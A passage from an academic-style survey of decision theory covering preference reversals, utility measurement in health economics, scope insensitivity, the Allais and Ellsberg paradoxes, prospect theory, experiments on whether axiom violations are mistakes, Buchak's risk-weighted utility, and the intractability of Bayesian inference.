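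Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so once they understood the money pump, but two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. The pump also requires the student to *buy* the long shot at the price he set for selling it, and people usually ask more when selling than they would pay when buying. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked other students for buying prices, reversals were less common.

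The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that students had been careless because little was at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the results supported the psychologists. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% of the prices they gave contradicted that choice when nothing depended on the answers, and 70% did when real money was at stake.

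Practice reduced preference reversals more than monetary incentives did. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for the bets in a repeated auction and told them the result each time. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. They may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or they may have copied the market price.

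### Two routes to the same utility

Researchers can use a gamble to measure utility in two ways. They can fix the probability and ask people what sure amount would be as good as the gamble, called the *certainty equivalent*. Or, as in the standard gamble, they can fix the sure amount and ask what probability would make the gamble equally good, called the *probability equivalent*.

Suppose a woman says that a 50% chance of £200 is as good to her as £80 for certain. If £200 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then £80 has a utility of 0.5. If we then ask her what chance of £200 would be as good as £80 for certain, she should say 50%. If she says 60%, that answer gives the same £80 a utility of 0.6.

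In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran this kind of check in four experiments and found serious inconsistencies in all of them. Random mistakes could bias the results, but not in the pattern they found. They suggest that when the question starts from a sure £80, people treat the money as already theirs, so they see the gamble as a chance to gain £120 or lose £80, and the possible loss makes them more cautious.

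Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value the same lotteries in four ways. For example, people stated how much money a 20% chance would have to offer to be as good as a 2% chance of $30. The table shows which lottery in each pair most people valued more highly.

| What people had to state | 2% chance of $30, or 20% chance of $3 | 18% chance of $30, or 20% chance of $27 |
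|---|---|---|
| An amount to win with a 20% chance | $30 | $27 |
| An amount to win with a 50% chance | $30 | $30 |
| A chance of winning $30 | $3 | $30 |
| A chance of winning $40 | $3 | $27 |

No two methods gave the same pair of answers. When two methods disagreed about the group's preference, at least half of the individuals also contradicted themselves.

Shubatt and Yang think this happens because unlike things are hard to compare. A 2% chance of $30 is obviously worse than a 20% chance of $30 and obviously better than a 20% chance of nothing. Between those extremes the comparison is hard, and people's answers are pulled towards the middle of the hard range. They overvalue a lottery equivalent to about $3 and undervalue one equivalent to about $27. This explains the first row of the table, because a 20% chance of $3 or $27 is easy to compare when the question already concerns a 20% chance.

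The same idea may explain preference reversal. In an earlier paper, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), Shubatt and Yang point out that reversals disappear when people value each bet by a probability instead of a price. The reversals should persist under rival theories in which people choose the safe bet because they would regret losing, or because a striking prize catches their attention.

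### Trading years of life for health

Health services use utilities to decide which treatments to pay for. They multiply the years a patient lives by the utility of her state of health, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0, to get *quality-adjusted life years*. One way to find the utility is the *time trade-off*. If a woman with severe arthritis thinks ten years in her present state would be as good as seven in full health, the utility of her state is 0.7. Another way is the *standard gamble*, which offers her an imaginary treatment that will either cure her or kill her. If she would accept a risk of death of up to 10%, the utility is 0.9.

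Her answers may be consistent, because the two methods make different assumptions. The time trade-off treats every year of life as equally valuable. If she most wants to see her children finish school, she may readily give up the last few years, which lowers the result. The standard gamble assumes that she weighs a risk of death as an expected utility maximiser would. Doctor and colleagues (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, combined the results of many studies and concluded that formulas can correct the bias in the standard gamble, and that the biases in the time trade-off may largely cancel out. But they applied the formulas only to averages.

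Two ways of measuring utilities can give similar averages even when they disagree about individuals. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) reviewed 12 studies that compared the time trade-off with other measures. The average difference between the time trade-off and other direct methods, mainly the standard gamble, was 0.01, but nine of the 12 studies reported poor agreement or none. Compared with questionnaires that infer utilities from patients' symptoms, the time trade-off could give average scores 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower, depending on the study.

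Differences of this size can change whether a health service funds a treatment. Suppose a treatment costs £90,000 and gives a patient ten years of full health instead of ten years with arthritis. If the utility of living with arthritis is 0.7, the treatment gains three quality-adjusted years at £30,000 each. If it is 0.6, the treatment gains four, at £22,500 each. A health service with a limit of £25,000 per quality-adjusted year would pay for it only in the second case.

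### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Governments sometimes need to put a value on things nobody buys, such as seabirds killed by an oil spill. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to base a claim for damages on surveys of what people would pay to prevent such harm. It hired a research group to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds would die, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

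This is *scope insensitivity*, where people's stated values don't respond to the size of what they are valuing. Exxon had an interest in the result, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company had put no pressure on them. The survey also described the birds as a share of the population, from "much less than 1%" in the first version to about 2% in the last, so people who paid attention to the percentages may have thought that all three numbers were small.

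Some insensitivity is reasonable, because an extra bird may matter less when thousands are already safe. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, mention a study in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for more land once they had 200 hectares. One of the 13 explanations they list for scope insensitivity is that people are paying for the satisfaction of doing a good deed. If so, the $80 people offered for the birds would be a real valuation of giving to a good cause, but weak evidence of how much they value the birds.

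Later surveys were more encouraging. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, counted more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, most of which showed some response to size. Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an Arctic oil spill, and the average rose from 1,086 kroner for a small spill to 1,869 for a very large one. But the response may still be too small. A common measure is the percentage by which payments rise when the quantity rises by 1%. For the birds, that figure is about 0.02. Some economists have proposed 0.2 as the minimum adequate figure, and at that rate people who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would pay about $200 for 200,000.

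The form of the question affected people's answers more than the number of birds did. In a related survey about oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when Desvousges and colleagues suggested that figure, but only 3% named a sum that large when they had to choose their own.

### Prices from a random number

An irrelevant number can change how much people say they would pay for something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and say whether they would pay that many dollars for various goods. The digits were obviously unrelated to the goods' value, unlike a suggested price, which someone could reasonably take as a clue to it. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers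 offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

Even so, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a computer trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people know how goods compare with one another but have little idea what any of them is worth in money, so an arbitrary first number can raise or lower all their valuations.

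Other researchers have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises. The effect was smaller than the original and not statistically significant. So the keyboard result is a poor guide to how much a random number usually changes the price people name.

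### Are some people simply more cautious?

If people have stable utilities for money, someone who is cautious in one gamble should usually be cautious in others. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle*, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) used six tasks to measure how willing 1,507 people were to take risks. People who were among the more daring on one task were often not among the more daring on another. They also seemed to use different strategies for different tasks, and Pedroni and colleagues suggested that people may construct their preferences when someone measures them.

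Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk preference, including gambling tasks, questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and reports of activities such as smoking. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with the gambling tasks but fairly well with one another. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference from the questionnaires, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from different tests. The factor was related to risky behaviour in daily life, and it hardly changed in the 109 people who took the tests again six months later.

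People have lasting differences in their willingness to take risks, but asking them about themselves reveals these differences better than watching them gamble for small sums. This is awkward for economists, who usually trust choices more than words. A person's general tendency to take risks also provides much less information than a utility function. It can show which of two people is more daring, but not what chance of £200 either would swap for £80.

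### Made up, misreported or missing

Many psychologists conclude that people *construct* their preferences when a question forces them to. On this view, the students had no fixed value for the long shot, and choosing and pricing led them to build different ones. Alternatively, people might have stable preferences but report them with random errors. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by assuming that everyone was equally prone to error on each task. If *p* is the share of cases in which a student truly prefers the safe bet, their results require *p*(1 − *p*) to equal 0.295. It can't exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits.

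That assumption may be too strict. Errors can make choices and prices disagree on average even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose that 60 people in 100 prefer the safe bet and 40 prefer the long shot. They choose the bet they prefer 90% of the time, but price it higher only 60% of the time because pricing is harder. Then 58 people will choose the safe bet (54 + 4) and 52 will price it higher (36 + 16). If the people who prefer the safe bet are also the worst at pricing, the gap can be much larger.

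O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which combinations of choices and prices stable preferences could produce, and compared these with the results of 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about errors, only 20% of the experiments were clearly incompatible with stable preferences, but this test is easy to pass. When they used more detailed data, in which the same people had both chosen and priced, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of results, though they note that their assumptions about errors could be at fault instead. In about half of the sets, prices made people look more cautious than choices did.

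Random error alone also doesn't easily explain the results from Shubatt and Yang's four methods, which pushed answers in predictable directions. Anyone who still holds that people have stable preferences has to suppose that their errors are biased in a way that depends on the question. This is plausible if people are unsure of their own values. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked people to value a lottery and then to say how certain they were of the answer. They call a person's doubt about her own best decision *cognitive uncertainty*. As Shubatt and Yang note, the people who were least sure gave values closest to the middle of the range, as someone would if she were guessing and didn't trust her first impression.

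But a person can be unsure what a lottery is worth to her either because she hasn't worked it out or because there is no exact amount to find. In the second case her preferences are *incomplete*, like those of the woman in the second section who could not rank a job in Leeds against one in Hull. Incompleteness is hard to detect because most experiments make people choose.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people decline to rank two gambles. To encourage honest answers, they used each person's rankings to estimate what she would want and paid her accordingly. About 40% of people said they could not rank at least one pair, though they rarely said this. They were unable to rank pairs just as often when they knew the exact probabilities, which suggests that the vagueness was mostly in their values rather than their beliefs. People's answers became less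 consistent when they had to choose.

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) told people that the same question would come up three times in a row and that at most one of the answers would count. Someone who prefers one lottery should choose it every time, since a mixture of a better and a worse option has a lower expected utility than the better one. Yet 71% of people changed their answer at least once, mainly on questions with no obviously better option, and some paid to have a coin decide. Forgetfulness can't explain this. Indifference could explain the switching, but an indifferent person has no reason to pay for a coin. Incomplete preferences could explain both, if people are uncomfortable settling a question on which they have no view. But so could complete preferences that violate the independence axiom, because someone with such preferences can prefer a mixture to either of its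 parts.

Of the three explanations, random error is the weakest on its own. The other two are compatible, because a person whose preferences have gaps must construct an answer when an experimenter insists on one. Both also allow for some values being stable, such as a preference for good wine over ordinary wine or a lasting taste for risk. The woman with two job offers will probably think mostly about money if she has to name the salary at which Hull would match Leeds, but she may think about her friends in Hull if she only has to choose between the jobs. Her two answers could conflict even if she reported both honestly.

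## Do people's choices follow expected utility, and are the departures mistakes?

People who can't say what a holiday in Bangkok is worth to them might still choose as if they knew. Savage's theorem starts from choices, and a person's choices could satisfy his axioms even if she made up every number she gave an interviewer. Critics of expected utility have therefore looked for simple choices that no utilities or credences could explain.

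### Allais's tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Somebody will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
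| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because the million is certain. They also choose D, because a 10% chance of five million looks much better than an 11% chance of one million.

Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1 million at 1, and let *x* be the utility of $5 million. An expected utility maximiser prefers A to B only if

1 > 0.10*x* + 0.89, which means that *x* is less than 1.1.

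She prefers D to C only if

0.10*x* > 0.11, which means that *x* is more than 1.1.

No value of *x* fits both choices, and the table shows why. In the first two columns, A is identical to C and B to D. The last column differs between the pairs but is the same for both options within each pair, so under the sure-thing principle it should not affect her choices.

Savage himself made choices that violate expected utility theory when Allais gave him a problem of this kind. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error. Allais did not think such choices were mistakes.

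### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) challenges the assignment of credences to people, as Allais's problem challenges the assignment of utilities. In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. For the same prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

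If the first choice reflects a credence, red must be more probable than black. The second requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides makes black more probable than red. There are only two outcomes, winning the prize and not winning it, so no adjustment to the person's utilities for money will help.

These choices do fit the cautious rule from the second section, which ranks options by their worst case. The urn might contain no black balls, so the worst case for a bet on black is a zero chance of winning, while a bet on red has a known chance of 1/3. The worst case for "red or yellow" is 1/3, while "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3. Somebody with imprecise credences can therefore make both choices without being confused.

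### Refusing a small bet

Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Economists traditionally explained this by saying that an extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences if she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth.

Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth less to her than the last $100 she already has. Repeating this step shows that each further $110 must be worth less than 10/11 of the $110 before it. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so gaining even an unlimited fortune is less than 11 times as good for her as losing $100 is bad. Each successive $100 she loses hurts more than the last, and losing $1,000 is more than 14 times as bad as losing $100. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning *any* sum, even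 a billion dollars.

Assuming that she would accept the small bet if she were rich does little to avoid the problem. If she refuses it whenever she has less than $300,000, then with $290,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

A better reply for a defender of expected utility is to attach utilities to gains and losses instead of total wealth. The axioms allow this because they don't define what counts as an outcome. This blocks Rabin's calculation, but it means that someone can value the same bank balance differently depending on how much she started with.

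### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky made that idea central to *prospect theory*, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The theory replaces utility with a *value function*, which measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position. It also replaces probabilities with *decision weights*. In the 1992 version, they estimated the value of a typical person's gain or loss *x* as

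*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before, and the 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is known as *loss aversion*. The weight of a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, 10% as about 19%, and 90% as about 71%. These weights are not credences. A person may know perfectly well that her chance is 10% and still let it influence her as if it were 19%.

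Together the two functions imply what Tversky and Kahneman called the *fourfold pattern*. The last column below gives the sure amount as good, or as bad, as each gamble.

| | Average result | Sure equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 |

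So the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, accepts a sure amount below the expected value of a likely win, and gambles to avoid a likely loss.

Loss aversion takes care of Rabin's bet. With these figures, she refuses to risk $100 for $110, but she will risk $1,000 on an even chance once the prize reaches about $2,700. The weights can also produce Allais's choices. In the 1992 version they apply to the chance of getting *at least* a given amount, which makes B worth *w*(0.99) + *w*(0.10) × (*x* − 1). Falling from certainty to 99% costs about ten times as much weight as falling from 11% to 10%. She now prefers A whenever *x* is below 1.47 and D whenever it is above 1.05, so anything in between gives both. (The estimated value function would put *x* at about 4. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to gambles over hundreds of dollars, and for millions it would have to flatten much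 faster.)

### How often the patterns appear

The original evidence for prospect theory has held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies. Their results matched the originals on 94% of the questions and on 12 of the 13 comparisons Kahneman and Tversky had drawn between questions, though the effects were often smaller. A weakness of both studies is that all the money was imaginary.

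Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected data from 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states the probabilities directly instead of describing a gamble in stages. When the risky options divide their probability equally between the best and worst prizes, the pattern tends to reverse, with more people choosing B and C than A and D.

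Ordinary carelessness can also produce what looks like Allais's pattern. Suppose everybody really prefers A to B and C to D, as expected utility allows. The first choice is easy, so only 10% get it wrong, but the second compares two long shots, and 40% get it wrong. Then 36% will choose A and D, and only 6% will choose B and C. So a difference in how common the two violations are is not enough to show that people's preferences violate expected utility. The evidence would be stronger if most people chose A in the first pair and most chose D in the second, because carelessness would not easily turn a majority into a minority.

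Given these findings, we can't safely say that people generally behave as Allais described. The findings don't support expected utility as a description of people's choices either. If choices depended only on the prizes and their probabilities, as the theory says, the pattern wouldn't reverse when the experimenter described the gambles differently.

### Letting people reconsider

Savage changed his mind when he thought about his choices. If most people did the same, their departures from the theory would look like mistakes, and the theory could survive as a standard that people accept but don't always meet.

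Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make Allais's choices for imaginary money, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common response.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with 147 volunteers in Germany and real payments. At first, 60 people violated the sure-thing principle, in no particular direction. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of them changed their choices to obey the principle. The other 87 had obeyed it at first, but 31 of them switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument. The total number of violations hardly changed, but 50 of the final 61 were of the kind Allais had defended. The participants may have been recognising good reasons, but so many moved so easily in both directions that few seem to have had a settled view to begin with.

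Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 subjects, mostly students, about the axioms before they made any choices. Subjects saw a series of rules drawn with coloured circles, each circle representing an unknown lottery with prizes of up to $30. A subject could let a rule determine her choice or choose for herself, and either decision could affect her pay. For the independence axiom, 83% were willing to let the rule determine their choice. To check that subjects were not agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed versions of the axioms. Only 14% were willing to follow reversed independence, on which someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must take a 30% chance of Bangkok over a 30% chance of Cardiff.

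The subjects then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules, and 75% of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. They then saw each broken rule next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, give up the rule or leave things as they were. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a simpler version online with 500 people, using only independence and its reverse. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way.

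| | Laboratory: all six axioms | Laboratory: independence | Online: independence | Online: reversed independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47 | 34 | 31 | 31 |
| Gave up the rule | 13 | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Left the conflict alone | 37 | 47 | 40 | 41 |
| Other changes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck read the first column as evidence that people often regard their violations as mistakes. For independence, the last two columns seriously weaken that reading, because people who had accepted an absurd rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had accepted the sensible one. Some of them were probably following instructions they didn't understand. Among online participants, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence as to obey it, whereas those who did worse tended to obey it.

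Leaving a conflict uncorrected isn't good evidence that a subject rejects the axiom on principle, either. Another of the six axioms requires you to prefer one lottery to another if, for every prize level, it gives you a better chance of winning at least that much. Ninety percent of subjects accepted this axiom, but they left 49% of their violations of it uncorrected.

Four years later, *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. It found that people were more willing to correct violations of an axiom than of its reverse for only two axioms. These were transitivity and the rule that if you choose an option from a menu of three, you should still choose it when one of the rejected options is removed. Independence, the axiom that Allais attacked, was not among them. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the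 menu rule, although the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that could make people more likely to reject the axioms. They left out the reversed rules, in case absurd alternatives made the real axioms look good, and chose lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break a rule. In one problem, the lottery with better overall chances paid nothing in exactly the cases where the other paid €30, which a person might bitterly regret. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom, and a mistake if she corrected it and ended up accepting the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could clearly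 classify were intentional. They could classify nearly half of their subjects, and 52% of these intentionally broke at least one axiom.

The two experiments used different sets of axioms and different lotteries, so their percentages don't directly conflict. On transitivity, which both tested, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people mostly corrected their violations, while Herweg and colleagues found more intentional violations than mistakes. A plausible explanation is that people accept a rule in the abstract but reject it when they see a case where following it could hurt them. If so, neither answer is obviously what they really think.

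### Gambles without the risk

Another way to test whether the fourfold pattern comes from attitudes to risk is to remove the risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes. In one, 90 boxes contained $25 and ten were empty, and the computer would open one at random. He also asked people to value a *mirror* of each lottery, which had the same boxes but paid the average of their contents. The mirror of this lottery pays $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values it at $17 has made a mistake.

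People made that kind of mistake on a large scale. On average, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed the pattern more strongly in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern were purely an attitude to risk, people would show it for lotteries but not for mirrors. Only 14% of the main group did this. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for unusual tastes is error caused by the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

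On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn objected that the experiment had mainly measured confusion. He, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu found that 75% of the participants made at least one error on the questions that checked whether they understood the payments. About 21% valued some worse prospects above better ones, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Someone who doesn't understand the task will tend to pick a number towards the middle of the scale, which is too high for a prospect worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. Guessing therefore produces the same pattern that prospect theory predicts. Among the participants who made no errors on those questions, the median valuations of mirrors were at or close to the correct amounts, while their valuations of lotteries still followed the fourfold pattern.

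Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were there to teach people the rules, and that their error rate fell sharply as they went along. He also showed that the result depends on using medians. When he used means instead, even the participants who made no errors misvalued mirrors in the direction of prospect theory. About three quarters of their deviations went that way, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was still strong.

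The two sides' figures are compatible. Among the careful participants, the typical person valued the mirrors correctly, but a sizeable minority got them wrong, mostly in the same direction. That minority supports Oprea's claim that difficulty alone can produce the fourfold pattern. But the typical careful person treated a lottery differently from its mirror, and difficulty doesn't explain that so easily, since the boxes were the same. Asking people to choose between a prospect and a sure amount, instead of asking them to price the prospect, avoids the problem of guesses in the middle of the scale, but the results so far conflict. Wu found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, while Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider that found almost none.

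Oprea has since said, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, that he was not rejecting prospect theory as a description of behaviour. His claim is about whether the weights reflect a person's mistakes or what she wants. An adviser should correct her mistakes but respect what she wants.

### Can caution be rational?

Suppose that part of the pattern is a real attitude to risk, one that people keep when they understand the choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such an attitude can be perfectly rational. Buchak thinks that, besides having credences and utilities, a person may decide how much an improvement should count when she has only some chance of getting it. A gamble with two outcomes is then worth

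*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)],

where *p* is her credence that she will get the better outcome and *r* is her own *risk function*. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², she is cautious, and an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. With more outcomes, each further step up gets its own weight. The mathematics is close to that of the 1992 weights, without the reference point, but Buchak offers it as a norm.

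With *r*(*p*) = *p*², B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² × (*x* − 1). The cautious person prefers A if *x* is below 2.99 and D if it is above 1.21, so Allais's choices are easy to justify. She cares about how a gamble spreads its outcomes, which is a feature of the whole gamble rather than of any one prize, and she hasn't misjudged any probabilities.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the theory can accommodate her choices. Getting nothing from B, after turning down a certain million, may feel much worse than getting nothing from D. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. Stecher and his co-authors (2020) offer a related explanation of Allais's choices, supported by laboratory experiments, that people dislike receiving nothing and aren't especially attracted to certainty. Redescribing the outcomes is reasonable when the feeling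 is real. But if a theorist can always add a feeling after seeing the choice, no choice could count against the theory. She might also prefer A out of caution, with no thought of regret.

A more troubling reply is that caution can give someone a reason to avoid information. Let *x* be 2, so that the cautious person values B at about 0.99 and prefers A, which is worth 1. Before she chooses, somebody offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is above 11. If it is, A and B both pay a million. If it isn't, B gives her a 10/11 chance of five million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will choose B. If she listens, then, she will get B's prize whichever ticket comes up, but before hearing the news she prefers A. She should therefore refuse the information, and even pay a little to avoid hearing it. An expected utility maximiser has no reason to do that unless the news itself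 is unpleasant or interferes with her choice in some other way.

Buchak accepts that a cautious person may sometimes be right to avoid evidence, because it could lead her to take a gamble that turns out badly. The person might instead hear the evidence and stick to an earlier decision to choose A. Whether she can rationally do so depends on how far a plan binds someone once circumstances have changed, which was also the question with Elga's two bets in the second section. This objection therefore shows that her attitude has a drawback, but not that it is irrational.

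Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017) question whether Buchak's theory yields the choices that made it attractive. Someone who wins a million dollars, or nothing, still faces a life that may go well or badly. Buchak's formula is meant to apply to everything a person cares about, so those uncertainties belong in the calculation. When Thoma and Weisberg included them in one natural way, the risk function that Buchak uses as an example no longer yielded Allais's choices. Buchak may be right that rationality permits more caution than expected utility allows, but showing that people who choose A and D are being cautious in that way would take a further argument.

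## If no real mind can do the full Bayesian calculation, what use is the ideal?

Buchak and her critics disagree about how a rational person should choose between gambles. But Buchak's rule and ordinary expected utility both require a complete set of credences, which nobody could store, let alone keep up to date.

Consider a woman with opinions about only two claims, that it will rain tomorrow and that her train will be late. There are four possible outcomes, and their probabilities add up to 1, so she needs three numbers to fix all four. In general, *n* yes-or-no claims can be true or false in 2^*n* combinations, which takes 2^*n* − 1 numbers. Ten claims need 1,023 numbers, and a hundred need about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Most people could list a hundred claims about their own kitchens. If she had written down a billion of the numbers for a hundred claims every second since the Big Bang, she would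 have finished about one three-thousandth of them.

She can avoid most of this if many of the claims have little to do with one another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a window and a street. Warm weather makes it more likely that the window is open and that there are people in the street. An open window is therefore a sign of people in the street, but only because it is a sign of warm weather. Once she knows whether it is warm, she learns nothing more about the street from the window. She needs one probability for warm weather, two for the window (one if it is warm and one if it isn't) and two for the street, so five numbers instead of seven. Computer scientists call a diagram of such dependencies a *Bayesian network*. If each of 100 claims depends directly on at most three others, 800 numbers are enough.

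### Why the calculation is hard

Storing the numbers may therefore be manageable, but calculating other probabilities from them can still be very hard. Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and a long list of rules, such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". She tosses a fair coin to decide whether to invite each guest. The probability that the resulting guest list breaks no rules is above zero if at least one acceptable list exists, and zero otherwise. So anyone who could calculate that probability exactly would know whether such a list exists.

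Nobody has found a method that solves every puzzle of this kind without the time exploding as the number of guests grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for all these puzzles. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is essentially because such networks can encode the puzzles.

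Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding approximate answers is NP-hard too. The host's party shows why, because 100 very rough estimates would be enough to solve her puzzle. Suppose she can quickly estimate any probability to within 0.49, which is hardly better than guessing. She asks for the probability that Ann is on the list, given that the list breaks no rules. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability must be above zero, so some acceptable list includes Ann, and the host invites her. If the estimate is lower, the true probability must be below 1, so some acceptable list omits Ann, and the host leaves her out. She then asks about Bob, given her decision about Ann, and continues through all 100 guests. Her final list solves the puzzle if a solution exists, and otherwise she will find that it breaks a rule.

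These *worst-case* results imply that no method is likely to be fast on every network, but many particular networks may be easy. Dagum and Luby later found a fast random-sampling method for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from near-certainties, like the host's rules, which allow no exceptions. Computer programs also solve many large puzzles like the guest-list one, although, as *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) points out, their users can't tell in advance which ones will be manageable.

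Psychologists who defend Bayesian theories of the mind often reply that people only approximate the calculation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that approximating can be intractable too. They consider the task of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. When psychologists' approximate methods run quickly on a computer, it is because the problems they are working on happen to be easy.

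Kwisthout and colleagues want psychologists to specify what makes those problems easy, and to show that the problems people face have those features. For example, computers can find the most probable explanation exactly in a reasonable time if the network isn't too tangled, so approximation is unnecessary in that case. Researchers know less about which restrictions would help approximate methods, according to *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016).

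This is a problem for the Bayesian sampler and similar theories, which assume that people imagine cases roughly as often as they are likely to occur. In a tangled network, producing even one such case can be as hard as calculating the probability. A psychologist who attributes judgements to sampling still has to explain why the samples are easy to get.

### Shopping, chess and the digits of pi

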